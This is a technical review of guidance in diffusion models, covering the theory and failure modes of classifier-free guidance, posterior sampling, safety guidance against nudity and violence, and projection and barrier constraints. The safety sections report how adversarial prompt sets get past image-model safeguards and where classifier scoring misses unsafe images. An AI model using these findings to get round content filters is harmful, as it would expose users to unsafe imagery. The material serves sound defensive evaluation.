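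Their third theorem concerns imperfect scores. For any average squared error ε above zero, there are classes on two intervals, and score estimates within that error, for which strong guidance almost always sends samples outside the data's support. The guidance strength needed grows only like √(ln ln(1/ε)), which is about 2.3 even when ε is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ (ignoring constants). The guided path goes past the edge of the data before it returns. Almost no training data lie there, so a network can be badly wrong in that region and still have a tiny average error.

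This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that trained networks typically make such errors. It does mean that raising γ cannot guarantee validity. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest using the largest γ at which the path does not swing out and come back.

### The output depends on the sampler

Stochastic diffusion samplers such as DDPM add fresh noise at each step, while deterministic ones such as DDIM do not. Without guidance, both produce the same distribution if the scores are exact and the steps are small. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, show that this equivalence does not hold with guidance.

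In the first example, the label c is drawn from a standard Gaussian, each data point is c plus standard Gaussian noise, and the user asks for c = 0. Every distribution involved is a Gaussian centred at zero, so they differ only in variance.

| Strength γ | Tilted distribution | Guided, stochastic | Guided, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
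| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

The formulas are 2/(γ + 1), (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ − 1) and 2^(1−γ). At guidance strength γ = 10, switching from the stochastic to the deterministic sampler with the same networks cuts the variance by a factor of more than 50.

Bradley and Nakkiran also show that, in the limit of small steps, each guided step of the stochastic sampler is the sum of an ordinary deterministic denoising step for the conditional distribution and a step of Langevin dynamics. Langevin dynamics follows a score and adds noise, and would sample the distribution with that score if it ran long enough at one noise level. Here, the score is that of the noisy tilted distribution with exponent 2γ − 1.

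The proof is simple arithmetic. Half of the conditional score plus half of the score tilted with exponent 2γ − 1 equals the guided score with strength γ. The Langevin part targets a sharper distribution than the user asked for, but it runs for only one step at each noise level and does not converge. This analysis does not cover the deterministic sampler, which is more common. Bradley and Nakkiran note that results from the two samplers often look alike on real images, but they do not explain why.

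Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive an exact formula for the deterministic case. The output density is the tilted density multiplied by

exp(−½ · γ(γ − 1) · ∫ g² · ‖conditional score − unconditional score‖² dt),

where the integral follows the path that leads to the output, and g² is the rate at which noising adds variance. An output therefore loses probability if its path runs through regions where the two scores disagree. Evaluating the formula requires tracing the whole path, so it explains the error better than it removes it. It does suggest a better schedule. In a common setup g² varies about a hundredfold, so a constant strength has most of its effect at high noise. Jiang and Ma spread the effect more evenly, and on three versions of the image model Stable Diffusion this gave a better tradeoff between variety and fidelity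 at high strengths.

Jiang and Ma cite a proof by Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues that guidance recovers the correct conditional distribution in an infinite-dimensional limit, but has errors in the mean and variance at any finite dimension. Images have many dimensions, so one-dimensional examples may exaggerate the problem.

### A closed form, and tests on image models

The interval example assumes that the unconditional model represents every class accurately. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that real unconditional models are cruder than conditional ones. Their analysis represents the unconditional distribution as a single Gaussian and the conditional distribution as a mixture of Gaussians whose peaks are all equally far from its centre.

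For this model, they show that the density of the guided deterministic sampler is the product of two factors. The first is a stretched copy of the mixture, with each peak γ times as far from the centre and each variance γ times as large. The second is a weight that favours outputs close to the one the sampler would produce from a starting noise of zero.

In their one-dimensional example, the conditional distribution has peaks at −3 and 3, each with variance 1, and the unconditional distribution is a standard Gaussian. At γ = 3, the stretched peaks are at −9 and 9, each with variance 3. The weight then pulls samples back towards zero. By the formula, the density one standard deviation inside the right-hand peak is seven times the density one standard deviation outside it, and half of the positive samples are below about 8.1. The guided distribution barely overlaps the conditional one. It also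 differs from the tilted distribution, which has symmetric peaks at −9 and 9, each with variance 1.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the pull towards the zero-noise output has a limit, since the weight never becomes narrower than one of the original peaks, however large γ is. Their model therefore predicts that outputs will become more alike but not identical.

They tested these predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX-Klein-9B and image models they trained on ImageNet. Raising the guidance strength γ moved samples along the predicted directions and had no net effect along random ones. Another test used prompts whose images split about evenly between two options at γ = 1, such as a subject facing left or right. For each prompt, they generated images from the same 512 starting noises at each strength. As γ rose, a growing share showed the option that appeared in the zero-noise image, though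 some variety remained.

This is good evidence that guidance changes proportions that the user never asked to change. It supports the direction of change that the theory predicts more than the exact formula, because the researchers had to use an approximation after a starting noise of zero gave badly distorted images. They also used a vision-language model, rather than people, to label which option each image showed.

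### Judging the predicted clean image

Many methods avoid training a classifier on noisy images by applying a classifier or measurement rule for clean data to the predicted clean sample E[x₀ | x], which the diffusion model already provides. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) is the best-known example. The user can change the rule without new training, but the method applies the classifier to the average of the possible clean samples given x, instead of averaging the classifier's output over those samples as exact conditioning requires.

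Suppose clean data are −1 or 1 with equal probability, and a classifier estimates the probability of validity as G(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5))), which is almost 0 at −1 and 0.993 at 1. Let q be the probability that a noisy sample came from 1. Then h, the expected value of G given the noisy sample, is about 0.993q, and the correct steering term is ∇q/q. The predicted clean sample is 2q − 1.

At q = 0.5 the prediction is 0, a value that never occurs in the data. The classifier's output there is 0.007, although h is about 0.5. The resulting steering term is about 20∇q, ten times the correct 2∇q. At q = 0.95, it is only about a third of the correct size. These errors depend on how the classifier behaves between −1 and 1, where it had no training examples. If the rule allowed both values but the classifier gave 0 a low score, the method would steer samples when no steering was needed.

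Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, examine such errors at every noise level. They replace the data distribution with a finite set of samples, which turns the intractable average into a computable weighted sum. This sum closely approximates the right answer for any measurement rule.

On small test problems with exact scores, DPS missed some valid modes, gave others the wrong weight, and produced points inconsistent with the measurement. Tuning its step size helped only in some cases. More elaborate methods, which replace the single predicted point with a Gaussian around it, also returned data modes inconsistent with the measurement, even when only one mode fitted. Burns and Fridovich-Keil warn that this kind of error could lead a medical scanner to show a tumour-free image of a patient with a tumour. They acknowledge that such methods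 often produce high-quality samples in practice. *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) lists second-order corrections and sequential Monte Carlo among the alternatives.

### An accurate classifier can steer badly

Even a classifier trained at every noise level may give poor guidance because, as with any learned h, small ripples in an accurate estimate can make its gradient inaccurate. Sahu and colleagues prove that this can happen for almost any data distribution and label, provided the label is sometimes uncertain. They construct classifiers whose divergence from the true label probabilities goes to zero while the error of the steering term stays fixed or grows without limit. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, differs from this divergence only by a constant, so a near-minimal loss doesn't rule out poor guidance.

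Their numerical example has 50 dimensions and a label probability that varies between 0.2 and 0.8. As the rapid ripples shrank in height, the divergence fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, but the mean squared error of the steering term stayed near 0.34, which is larger than the true term's mean square of about 0.2. When the ripples shrank more slowly, the divergence fell tenfold but the steering error rose from about 4 to 300.

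The paper also shows that if the classifier is as smooth as the true label probabilities, a divergence of ε² guarantees a mean squared steering error of order d·ε, where d is the dimension. Sahu and colleagues prove that the dependence on ε cannot be improved in general, so halving the guaranteed error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

Their bound also contains a factor of 1/P(y), where P(y) is the label's overall frequency, so the guarantee is weakest for rare labels. For γ > 1, they bound the distance from an ideal guided sampler, and the factor becomes at least 1/P(y)^γ. With γ = 3 and a label frequency of 1%, 1/P(y)^γ is a million. They add that some of the smoothness conditions may fail for typical deep networks.

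The choice of classifier can affect the samples even without artificial ripples. In the toy experiments of *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025), samples followed entirely different paths under different classifiers. With a linear classifier and a guidance strength of one, a substantial share of the samples landed in the wrong class.

### Guidance on masked text

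Some diffusion models for text start with every token masked and reveal the tokens one by one. Guidance multiplies the conditional rate at which each token appears, raised to the power γ, by the unconditional rate, raised to the power 1 − γ. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) solves this process exactly for one and two tokens, assuming perfect networks.

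Guidance samples exactly the tilted distribution when the text has one token, but generally not when it has two. Suppose a model writes "apple brandy" half the time, and "apple juice" and "orange squash" a quarter of the time each, and the user wants a drink without alcohol. No text belongs to both the alcoholic and non-alcoholic classes, so the conditional and tilted distributions both give each permitted drink a probability of 1/2. But by the formula of He and colleagues, guidance at γ = 5 returns apple juice 34% of the time and orange squash 66%.

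The distortion comes from the shared word "apple". When the sampler reveals the first word first, guidance makes "apple" less likely because it often leads to "brandy". The sampler can still produce "apple juice" by revealing "juice" first, so the share of "apple juice" never falls below a third. A rule against one text therefore also makes harmless texts that share words with it less likely.

If the two classes share no token in any position, raising the guidance strength above one has no effect. In the interval example, by contrast, samples crowd towards the edge even though the classes are separate. The difference arises because Gaussian noise blurs separate classes together, while a mask either hides a token completely or shows it exactly.

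### Why people use guidance anyway

Guidance works very well for the many users who want a good picture and don't care whether it is a faithful draw from the conditional distribution. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, reports that the Fréchet inception distance (FID) of the image model DiT-XL/2 fell from 9.62 without guidance to 2.27 at γ = 1.5. FID measures how far the features of generated images are from those of real ones.

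FID compares whole sets of images, so it penalises lost variety as well as poor image quality. If the conditional model had been perfect, its unguided samples would already have matched the real images, and guidance could only have made the match worse. Since moderate guidance improved FID, it must have compensated for some of the model's errors. Exact conditioning on a flawed model may therefore give worse images than guidance does.

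Bradley and Nakkiran distinguish two possible benefits of guidance. It may move samples towards a distribution that people prefer to the real one, for example one with less clutter. It may also keep samples in regions where the network learned the score well. They think both are likely. In a small experiment, their network was accurate only near the largest cluster of data, and guidance concentrated the samples there.

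Increasing guidance stops improving FID at fairly low strengths. Pfrommer and colleagues note that the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier recognises images with confidence, keeps rising after FID has begun to worsen, and that very strong guidance saturates the colours. Bradley and Nakkiran found that extra Langevin steps sometimes produced good images without any guidance, though they required more computation. A slower sampler that does not sharpen the distribution may therefore provide some of the quality that users get from guidance.

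## Do safety guidance terms keep image models out of unsafe content?

Safety guidance steers an image model away from nudity, violence or other unwanted content during generation, without retraining it. It makes unsafe images rarer, but no current method rules them out. On 1,000 adversarial prompts designed to make the open model Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce nudity, the leading methods of 2026 still let through about one unsafe image in six. The exact steering term explains much of what goes wrong with the approximate ones.

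### What each method adds

Let D be the clean image that the network predicts from the current noisy image without a prompt, D(c) its prediction with the user's prompt c, and D(u) its prediction with a description u of unsafe content, such as "nudity". Since the score depends linearly on the predicted clean image, classifier-free guidance amounts to replacing D with D + γ·(D(c) − D). The table shows how five safety methods alter the prediction.

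| Method | Change to the prediction | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Negative prompting | −w·(D(u) − D) | Constant |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) | −μ·(D(u) − D) | Depends on the distance between D(c) and D(u) |
| SAFREE | Replaces D(c) with D(c′) | None; c′ is the prompt with unsafe directions removed |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance (DNG) | −w·(D(c, u) − D(c)) | Estimated odds that the image will show u |
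| Shielded Diffusion | +w·(D − y) for each forbidden image y | r/‖D − y‖ − 1 within distance r of y, otherwise 0 |

Negative prompting applies the same weight whether or not the image is heading towards the unsafe content, while SLD varies the weight. *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes SLD's weight, μ, as proportional to the distance between the predictions for the user's prompt and for the unsafe description. A large distance suggests that the image is safe, so the weight tends to be largest when the image is least likely to be unsafe.

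SAFREE takes the prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model, and projects it away from the directions that correspond to a list of unsafe words. Shielded Diffusion uses images instead of words. With a single forbidden image y, its term moves any prediction less than a distance r from y directly away from y until it is r away, and leaves other predictions unchanged.

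### The exact safe denoiser

Let q be the probability that the current noisy image came from an unsafe clean image. D averages over the possible clean images, so it splits into a safe and an unsafe part:

D = (1 − q)·D_safe + q·D_unsafe.

Solving for D_safe gives the theorem of Kim and colleagues:

D_safe = D + β*·(D − D_unsafe), with β* = q/(1 − q).

The weight β* is the odds q/(1 − q), where q is the probability that the noisy image came from unsafe data. It is about 0.01 when q is 0.01, 1 when q is 0.5, and 9 when q is 0.9. Replacing D with D_safe gives exactly the h-transform, with completion probability h = 1 − q.

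A small example shows why the weight has to vary. Suppose one number measures nudity, and it is 0 for every safe image and 10 for every unsafe one. The correct safe prediction is then always 0.

| q | Exact weight | Ordinary prediction | With exact weight | With constant weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 | −9.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 8 |

A constant weight of 1 is correct only at q = 0.5. When the image is almost certainly safe, D is far from D_unsafe, so the constant weight pushes the prediction far past every real image. When the image is probably unsafe, D is already close to D_unsafe, so the constant weight barely moves the prediction. Changing the constant does not help, because any increase large enough to fix the unsafe case makes the safe case worse. In a two-dimensional test by Kim and colleagues, half the theoretical weight let some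 samples into the unsafe region, while twice the weight also removed safe data next to it.

The same problem appears in the probabilities of finished images. Exact conditioning multiplies an image's probability by 1 − p(u | x), the chance that it does not show the unsafe content. Once the noise is gone, a negative prompt with weight w corresponds to dividing by p(u | x)^w. With w = 1, this favors an image with a 0.01% chance of showing nudity over one with a 1% chance by a factor of 100, although exact conditioning weights them almost equally.

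### From the theorem to the code

Computing β* and D_unsafe exactly would require a pass over billions of training images at every step, so the working algorithm makes several substitutions. Each one means that part of the proof no longer applies.

The method approximates D_unsafe with a weighted average of reference images. The nudity tests used 515 of these, all generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 and flagged by NudeNet, a nudity classifier. The theorem's D_unsafe covers everything unsafe that the model can produce, whereas this average covers only content that resembles the references. Increasing the number of references from 200 to 500 lowered the unsafe rate, which suggests that coverage matters.

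The algorithm sets β* to η times a kernel average, where η is a tuned constant and the kernel measures how close the current image is to each reference. This keeps the numerator of the odds, the density of unsafe data, but drops the denominator, the density of safe data. The true odds grow without limit as an image becomes certain to be unsafe, but the kernel never exceeds 1, so by the published formulas the weight never exceeds η, which is 0.33 with SAFREE and 0.03 with SLD. The exact weight passes 0.33 when q is only 0.25. A tuned weight also removes the guarantee that the corrected prediction is an average of safe images, so the prediction may not correspond to any safe distribution.

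*Safety-Guided Flow* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers and a colleague, describes a further change. The code measures closeness from the predicted clean image with a fixed-width kernel, instead of from the noisy image with a width that matches the noise level. The kernel values are therefore no longer the probabilities that Bayes' theorem requires. The method also shares a weakness of diffusion posterior sampling, which evaluates an average image instead of the possible outcomes.

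The algorithm also switches the correction off after the first 22% of the noise schedule, because Kim and colleagues found that a blend of unsafe images acts as structured noise once the sampler works on details. Exact conditioning has no such cut-off, and β* keeps growing until the end on a path that is still heading for an unsafe image.

The last gap is that the algorithm's odds don't take the prompt into account. In text-to-image generation, it corrects only D, the prediction without a prompt, and then adds the usual amplified push towards the prompt. For an adversarial prompt that leads to nudity 96% of the time, the correct odds of nudity are already 24 to 1 at the start of sampling, while the odds without a prompt may be tiny.

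After these changes, the theorem still motivates the direction of the push but no longer guarantees anything about the output, so whether the method works has to be tested by experiment.

### Tests on adversarial prompts

Kim and colleagues used three sets of prompts that other researchers designed to get nudity out of image models: Ring-A-Bell with 79 prompts, UnlearnDiff with 116 and MMA-Diffusion with 1,000. They generated the images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 50 steps and counted an image as unsafe if NudeNet gave nudity a probability above 0.6. To measure the effect on ordinary use, they computed FID (lower is better) on 10,000 harmless prompts. The table adds results on the same prompts for two later methods, Safety-Guided Flow and the method of *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026).

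| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.0 |
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.5 |
| SLD + safe denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% | 36.6 |
| SLD + Safety-Guided Flow | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% | 36.8 |
| SLD + Decoupled Safety Control | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 32.7 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.3 |
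| SAFREE + safe denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% | 22.6 |
| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% | 23.7 |
| SAFREE + Decoupled Safety Control | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 21.0 |

The safe denoiser helped in every combination and added only about 0.02 seconds per image. It helped SLD most on MMA-Diffusion, whose prompts avoid the explicit words that text-based methods rely on. Without any text-based method, it lowered the rate on those prompts to 63.3%, close to SAFREE's 60.1%. Even combined with SAFREE, it left nearly half of the images unsafe.

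The design somewhat favours the method, because the same model produced the reference and test images, and the same classifier, at the same threshold, chose the references and scored the results. An attacker seeking nudity unlike that in the 515 references would probably succeed more often than these figures suggest.

On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, the unsafe rate on Ring-A-Bell was 30.4% without protection, 27.8% with SAFREE and 20.3% with the safe denoiser. With 79 prompts, those rates correspond to 24, 22 and 16 images, so the results differ by at most eight images. FID and agreement with the prompt hardly changed.

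### Removing one class of image

The side effects are easier to see in a test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Kim and colleagues used photographs of Chihuahuas as the forbidden references for a model that generates images by class, then generated 50 images for each class, including Chihuahuas.

| Measure | No protection | Safe denoiser | Shielded Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
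| Requested Chihuahuas recognised as such | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| Other 999 classes recognised correctly | 76% | 14% | 1% |
| Precision (realism) | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Recall (variety) | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The method removed Chihuahuas completely but ruined most of the other classes. The paper's main comparison includes only the Chihuahua rate, precision and recall, and the losses in precision and recall look moderate. The fall from 76% to 14% appears in an appendix. Exact conditioning would have left the other classes almost unchanged, because a model asked for a teapot hardly ever generates a Chihuahua.

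In a second test, the safe denoiser erred in the opposite direction. A model that generates portrait photographs produced women 64% of the time, and the researchers gave the safe denoiser 1,000 photographs of women to avoid. The share of women fell only to 55.6%. Exact conditioning would have brought it to zero. The exact weight at the start of sampling is 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8, but the tuned constant capped the weight at 0.05. The constant evidently has to be tuned for each task, because a good value for one may be far too weak or too strong for another.

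### When should the guidance act?

*Safety-Guided Flow* replaces the safe denoiser's term with the gradient of a potential E, which rises as an image moves away from the unsafe references. The paper shows that the working version of the safe denoiser pushes in the same direction, and that Shielded Diffusion is similar to this gradient with a cut-off at radius r. It also tries to prove that guidance works best early in sampling.

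Let m(x) be a margin that is positive in the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Time s runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished image), the model's own motion is f, and the guidance adds w(s)·∇E. The theorem makes two assumptions about a layer around the boundary where |m| is at most δ. First, the guidance increases the margin at a rate of at least μ per unit of strength. Second, the model's own motion changes the margin at a rate of at most L·|m|. For constant L, the theorem promises a margin of at least δ at time s_c if

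e^(L·s_c)·m(x₀) + μ·∫₀^(s_c) e^(L·(s_c − u))·w(u) du ≥ δ,

where x₀ is the starting noise. The factor e^(L·(s_c − u)) is largest for small u, so a given amount of guidance counts for more if the sampler applies it earlier. The interval from 0 to s_c is the "critical window". Switching the guidance off afterwards is safe if, from then on, the unmodified model never leaves the safe region.

The second assumption is very strong. m is 0 on the boundary, so the model's own motion can never carry an image across it. A sample that began in the safe region would then stay safe even without guidance, so the assumption rules out the problem that guidance is meant to prevent. The paper concedes that the assumption is strong, but argues that an image near the unsafe region must be almost finished, and that the model makes only small changes at that stage.

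The proof also replaces −|m| with m, which is correct only on the unsafe side of the boundary. On the safe side, the model may pull an image back towards the boundary, so the effect of early guidance fades. Suppose the margin starts at 0, the strength w is constant and L·s_c = 1. The theorem guarantees a margin of 1.72·μw/L, but its assumptions allow the model to reduce the margin at the rate L·m, which would leave a final margin of only 0.63·μw/L. The argument for early guidance therefore holds for samples still on the unsafe side, but the proof does not establish the stated safety margin.

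The experiments are better evidence. The researchers used SAFREE and Safety-Guided Flow together and varied the period of guidance in three ways: they lengthened it at constant strength, lengthened it while keeping the total amount of guidance fixed, and moved a short period to later times. In each case, guidance during roughly the first 20% to 40% of sampling gave the lowest unsafe rates. Lengthening the period at constant strength only added guidance, yet it made the results worse. The theorem cannot explain this, because extra guidance never hurts in its formula.

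Stopping guidance early also preserves image quality. In a test on a model that had memorised its training images, guidance throughout sampling cut a measure of similarity to those images from 0.437 to 0.317, with an FID of 43.1. Guidance that stopped early cut it almost as much, to 0.328, with a better FID of 32.4.

### Estimating the odds during sampling

Dynamic Negative Guidance comes closest to the exact weight. It estimates the probability p that the image will show the unsafe content by comparing, at each step, how well the model predicts the path so far with and without that content, and uses p/(1 − p) as the weight. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Removal Guidance* that this formula is very sensitive to errors in p when p is close to 1. An estimate of 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and an estimate of 0.99 gives 99, so an error of one percentage point roughly doubles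 the weight.

In their tests on text-to-image models, however, the estimate of p usually stayed too low to have much effect, possibly because "not nudity" is not a coherent category that the model can represent. They had to amplify the estimate with a temperature setting. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 cut the unsafe rate on MMA-Diffusion from 72.8% to 7.9%, but images for harmless prompts matched their prompts less well and were sometimes blurred or oversaturated.

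Choi and colleagues propose a weight based on a running score instead of odds. At each step, their method checks whether the network's prediction for the user's prompt is closer to its prediction for the unsafe description than to its prediction without a prompt, and combines the result with evidence from earlier steps to update the score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the method finds the smallest change to the prediction that brings the score back down to the threshold, then multiplies that change by a tuned factor of about 1.8. The weight grows in proportion to the excess, so small errors have small effects. However, the method does not target the constrained distribution, because capping this score is not the same as requiring the absence of nudity.

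| Method, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | P4D prompts | MMA-Diffusion | FID from the original model's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 85.4% | 94.9% | – |
| SAFREE | 52.9% | 61.1% | 55.8 |
| Negative prompting | 33.8% | 45.3% | 51.7 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 22.5% | 13.9% | 56.0 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 2.6% | 16.4% | 36.1 |

The last column compares images for harmless prompts with those that the unprotected model produces, so it measures unnecessary change more directly than the usual FID. Concept Removal Guidance changes these images least. Its unsafe rates are somewhat optimistic, however, because the researchers chose the words of the unsafe description by testing candidates on images from P4D and MMA-Diffusion. When they used eight words suggested by the chatbot Grok instead, the rates were 5.3% and 27.1%. The choice of words also affects the older methods. In this comparison,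 a plain negative prompt did better than SAFREE, even when SAFREE received the same words.

### Several kinds of harm at once

A real service has to block more than nudity, and blocking one kind of harm does little to block another. When Choi and colleagues set their method to remove only nudity, 87% to 91% of the images generated from adversarial violence prompts were still violent.

Putting every harm into one description can increase the share of harmful images. *When Safety Collides* tested SLD with different lists of unsafe words on 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts. The table gives the share of harmful images from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

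| Words in SLD's unsafe description | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (no protection) | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

For sexual prompts, adding the other six categories removed most of the protection, and guidance against hate alone slightly increased the harmful share. SAFREE showed the same pattern, with a harmful share of 32.6% when it targeted only the sexual category and 63.0% when it targeted all categories. The directions away from different harms differ, so they partly cancel when the method merges them.

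The exact safe denoiser would not have this problem. If q_k is the probability that the noisy image came from harm category k, and the categories do not overlap, the exact correction is the sum over k of q_k/(1 − q)·(D − D_k), where D_k is the average image in category k. For an image that is turning sexual but not violent, almost all of the correction would come from the sexual category. *When Safety Collides* roughly approximates this by picking, at each step, the category that best matches the direction of the user's prompt and guiding against only that category. On a broader set of harmful prompts, this cut SLD's harmful rate from 25.2% to 9.8%, but SAFREE's only from 41.5% to 37.5%.

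Choi and colleagues instead apply a separate correction for each harm in turn. Protecting against both nudity and violence raised the unsafe rate on MMA-Diffusion only from 16.4% to 20.5%, but it also changed harmless images more.

### Results in late 2026

*Decoupled Safety Control* has the lowest rates in the first table of test results. At each step, it compares the proposed safety correction with the direction that serves the prompt. Depending on their overlap, it applies the correction in full, removes part of the component that conflicts with the prompt, or adds nothing to the underlying method. These rules are engineering choices, with thresholds tuned on separate data, and are not derived from a target distribution. Unlike most of the earlier work, the paper also reports uncertainty. With SAFREE, the 95% confidence interval for the rate on MMA-Diffusion is 14.5% to 19.0%.

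Five human raters checked the same images. They judged 13.1% unsafe for this method with SAFREE, slightly below NudeNet's 16.7%, but 44.1% unsafe for SLD with Safety-Guided Flow, where NudeNet had found 29.7%. Some of the apparent progress on this benchmark may therefore come from the classifier missing unsafe images.

Many newer image models need only four to eight sampling steps, so small corrections have little time to accumulate, and larger ones spoil the image. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (Choi and Yoon, 2026) starts from the exact conditional formula and approximates it by applying a safety classifier to the predicted clean image, as diffusion posterior sampling does. With this method, a four-step model produced unsafe images for 7.5% of MMA-Diffusion prompts and 15.2% of Ring-A-Bell prompts. The MMA-Diffusion figure is not comparable with those for Stable Diffusion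 1.4, because the prompts target that model and newer models produce fewer unsafe images from them even without protection. Unprotected Stable Diffusion 3 produced unsafe images for 48.6% of these prompts, about half the rate of version 1.4.

All the automatic rates come from classifiers that run on finished images, so rejection sampling with the same classifier would bring the measured unsafe rate to zero by construction. Guidance would still reduce the computation needed. If every MMA-Diffusion prompt had the average unsafe rate, Stable Diffusion 1.4 would need about 26 attempts per accepted image without guidance, but only 1.2 with SAFREE and Decoupled Safety Control. But the accepted guided images would not follow the constrained distribution, because rejection removes only the flagged images and does not correct the distortions that guidance introduced among the rest.

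## Can projection and barrier methods guarantee valid diffusion samples?

Many constraints in robot planning and physical design can be written as formulas, unlike a constraint such as "no nudity". For example, a path that avoids an elliptical obstacle centred at (x₀, y₀) must satisfy ((x − x₀)/a)² + ((y − y₀)/b)² ≥ 1 at every waypoint. A sampler can use such a formula to compute how far a candidate is from the permitted set and which way to move it. Methods that do this can guarantee valid samples under certain conditions, but moving samples into the permitted set generally doesn't produce them in the same proportions as exact conditioning would.

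### Projecting the finished sample

Projection replaces a sample x with the nearest point in the permitted set C, the y in C that minimizes ‖y − x‖². If a sampler ends with a projection and the solver succeeds, the output is valid whatever the model produced. The solver is reliable when C is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The space around an obstacle isn't convex, so a solver may get stuck there without finding a valid point.

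Suppose a model's distribution is a standard normal and the rule is x ≥ 1. About 84% of samples fall below 1, and projection moves all of them to exactly 1.

| | Projected samples | Constrained distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of exactly 1 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Mean | 1.08 | 1.53 |
| Probability of exceeding 2 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The total variation distance between the projected and constrained distributions is 0.84, the same as between the unmodified model and the constrained distribution. Projection makes every sample valid but, by this measure, brings the distribution no closer to the target. If x were a bank's loss in a stress test, the projected samples would understate the frequency of losses above 2 by a factor of six.

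Simsir, Fardinfar and Oguz (2026), in *P3*, prove that this pile-up is general. The nearest valid point to an invalid sample always lies on the boundary of C, because every interior point has another valid point slightly closer to the sample. Projection therefore moves all the probability that the model gave to invalid outputs onto the boundary, which normally had probability zero.

### Projecting at every step

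Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024), in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*, project after every denoising update, so the score can keep pulling the sample back towards realistic data. For convex sets, they prove that after enough updates at a given noise level, an update from a projected point lands at least as close to C, on average, as one from an unprojected point. They also state that the final samples are always valid. They don't prove that the samples follow the constrained distribution, and they describe the target as the most likely valid point, which is x = 1 in the example above.

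Projecting at every step helps in that example. With the usual noise schedule, standard normal data have the same distribution at every noise level, and each denoising step turns x into x − γx + √(2γ)·z, where γ is the step size and z is fresh noise, so a sample projected to 1 can move away at the next step. As γ goes to zero, the sample distribution converges to the constrained distribution. With a finite step size, some samples still pile up at 1, and their share shrinks only roughly in proportion to √γ. About 14% of samples sit at exactly 1 when γ = 0.01, and about 1.5% when γ = 0.0001, which takes a hundred times as many steps.

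Smaller steps no longer solve the problem if the permitted set has two separate parts. Suppose the rule allows x ≤ −1 or x ≥ 2. The constrained distribution puts 12.5% of its probability in the right-hand part. Projection sends the 31% of starting points above 0.5 to the right, and with small steps almost no points cross the gap. Every output is valid, but the right-hand part gets about two and a half times its proper share. A similar problem arises when a planner can pass an obstacle on either side.

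In practice, repeated projection can preserve quality much better than a single projection at the end. Christopher and colleagues generated images of material microstructures with a prescribed porosity. Repeated projection met the target exactly and matched the image quality of a conditional diffusion model, whereas a single final projection visibly damaged the images. On two maps with obstacles absent from training, their method found a collision-free path every time, compared with 77% and 53% for a conditional diffusion planner. Their theorem does not cover these maps because the free space is not convex.

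### Barrier functions

A control barrier function b is positive in the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, treat each denoising step as a movement with velocity u, and require

∇b(x)·u + α(b(x)) ≥ 0,

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Inside the safe region, b may fall, but ever more slowly as the sample nears the boundary. On the boundary it can't fall, and outside it must rise. At each step, a small optimization finds the velocity closest to the model's own that satisfies this inequality. The theorem states that if the inequality holds for every waypoint at every step, safe waypoints stay safe and unsafe ones become safe with "almost probability 1".

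The theorem requires that b is known and differentiable and that some velocity satisfies the inequality at every step. At the centre of a round obstacle, ∇b is zero and b is negative, so no such velocity exists, and close to the centre the required velocity is very large. The steps must also be small. Suppose a point that must stay within a disc of radius 1 is on its edge, at (1, 0). Moving straight up satisfies the inequality because b does not change to first order, but a step of length 0.1 takes the point to (1, 0.1), which is outside the disc.

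The guarantee also needs the word "almost" because the inequality alone may not make an unsafe waypoint safe. If α is proportional to b, the inequality makes the waypoint approach the boundary exponentially but does not make it arrive. The proof relies on denoising noise to push it across, which is not certain to happen in a finite number of steps. In the paper's maze tests, the worst barrier values were less than a millionth below zero. Xiao and colleagues suggest that rounding errors or movement between steps may be the cause.

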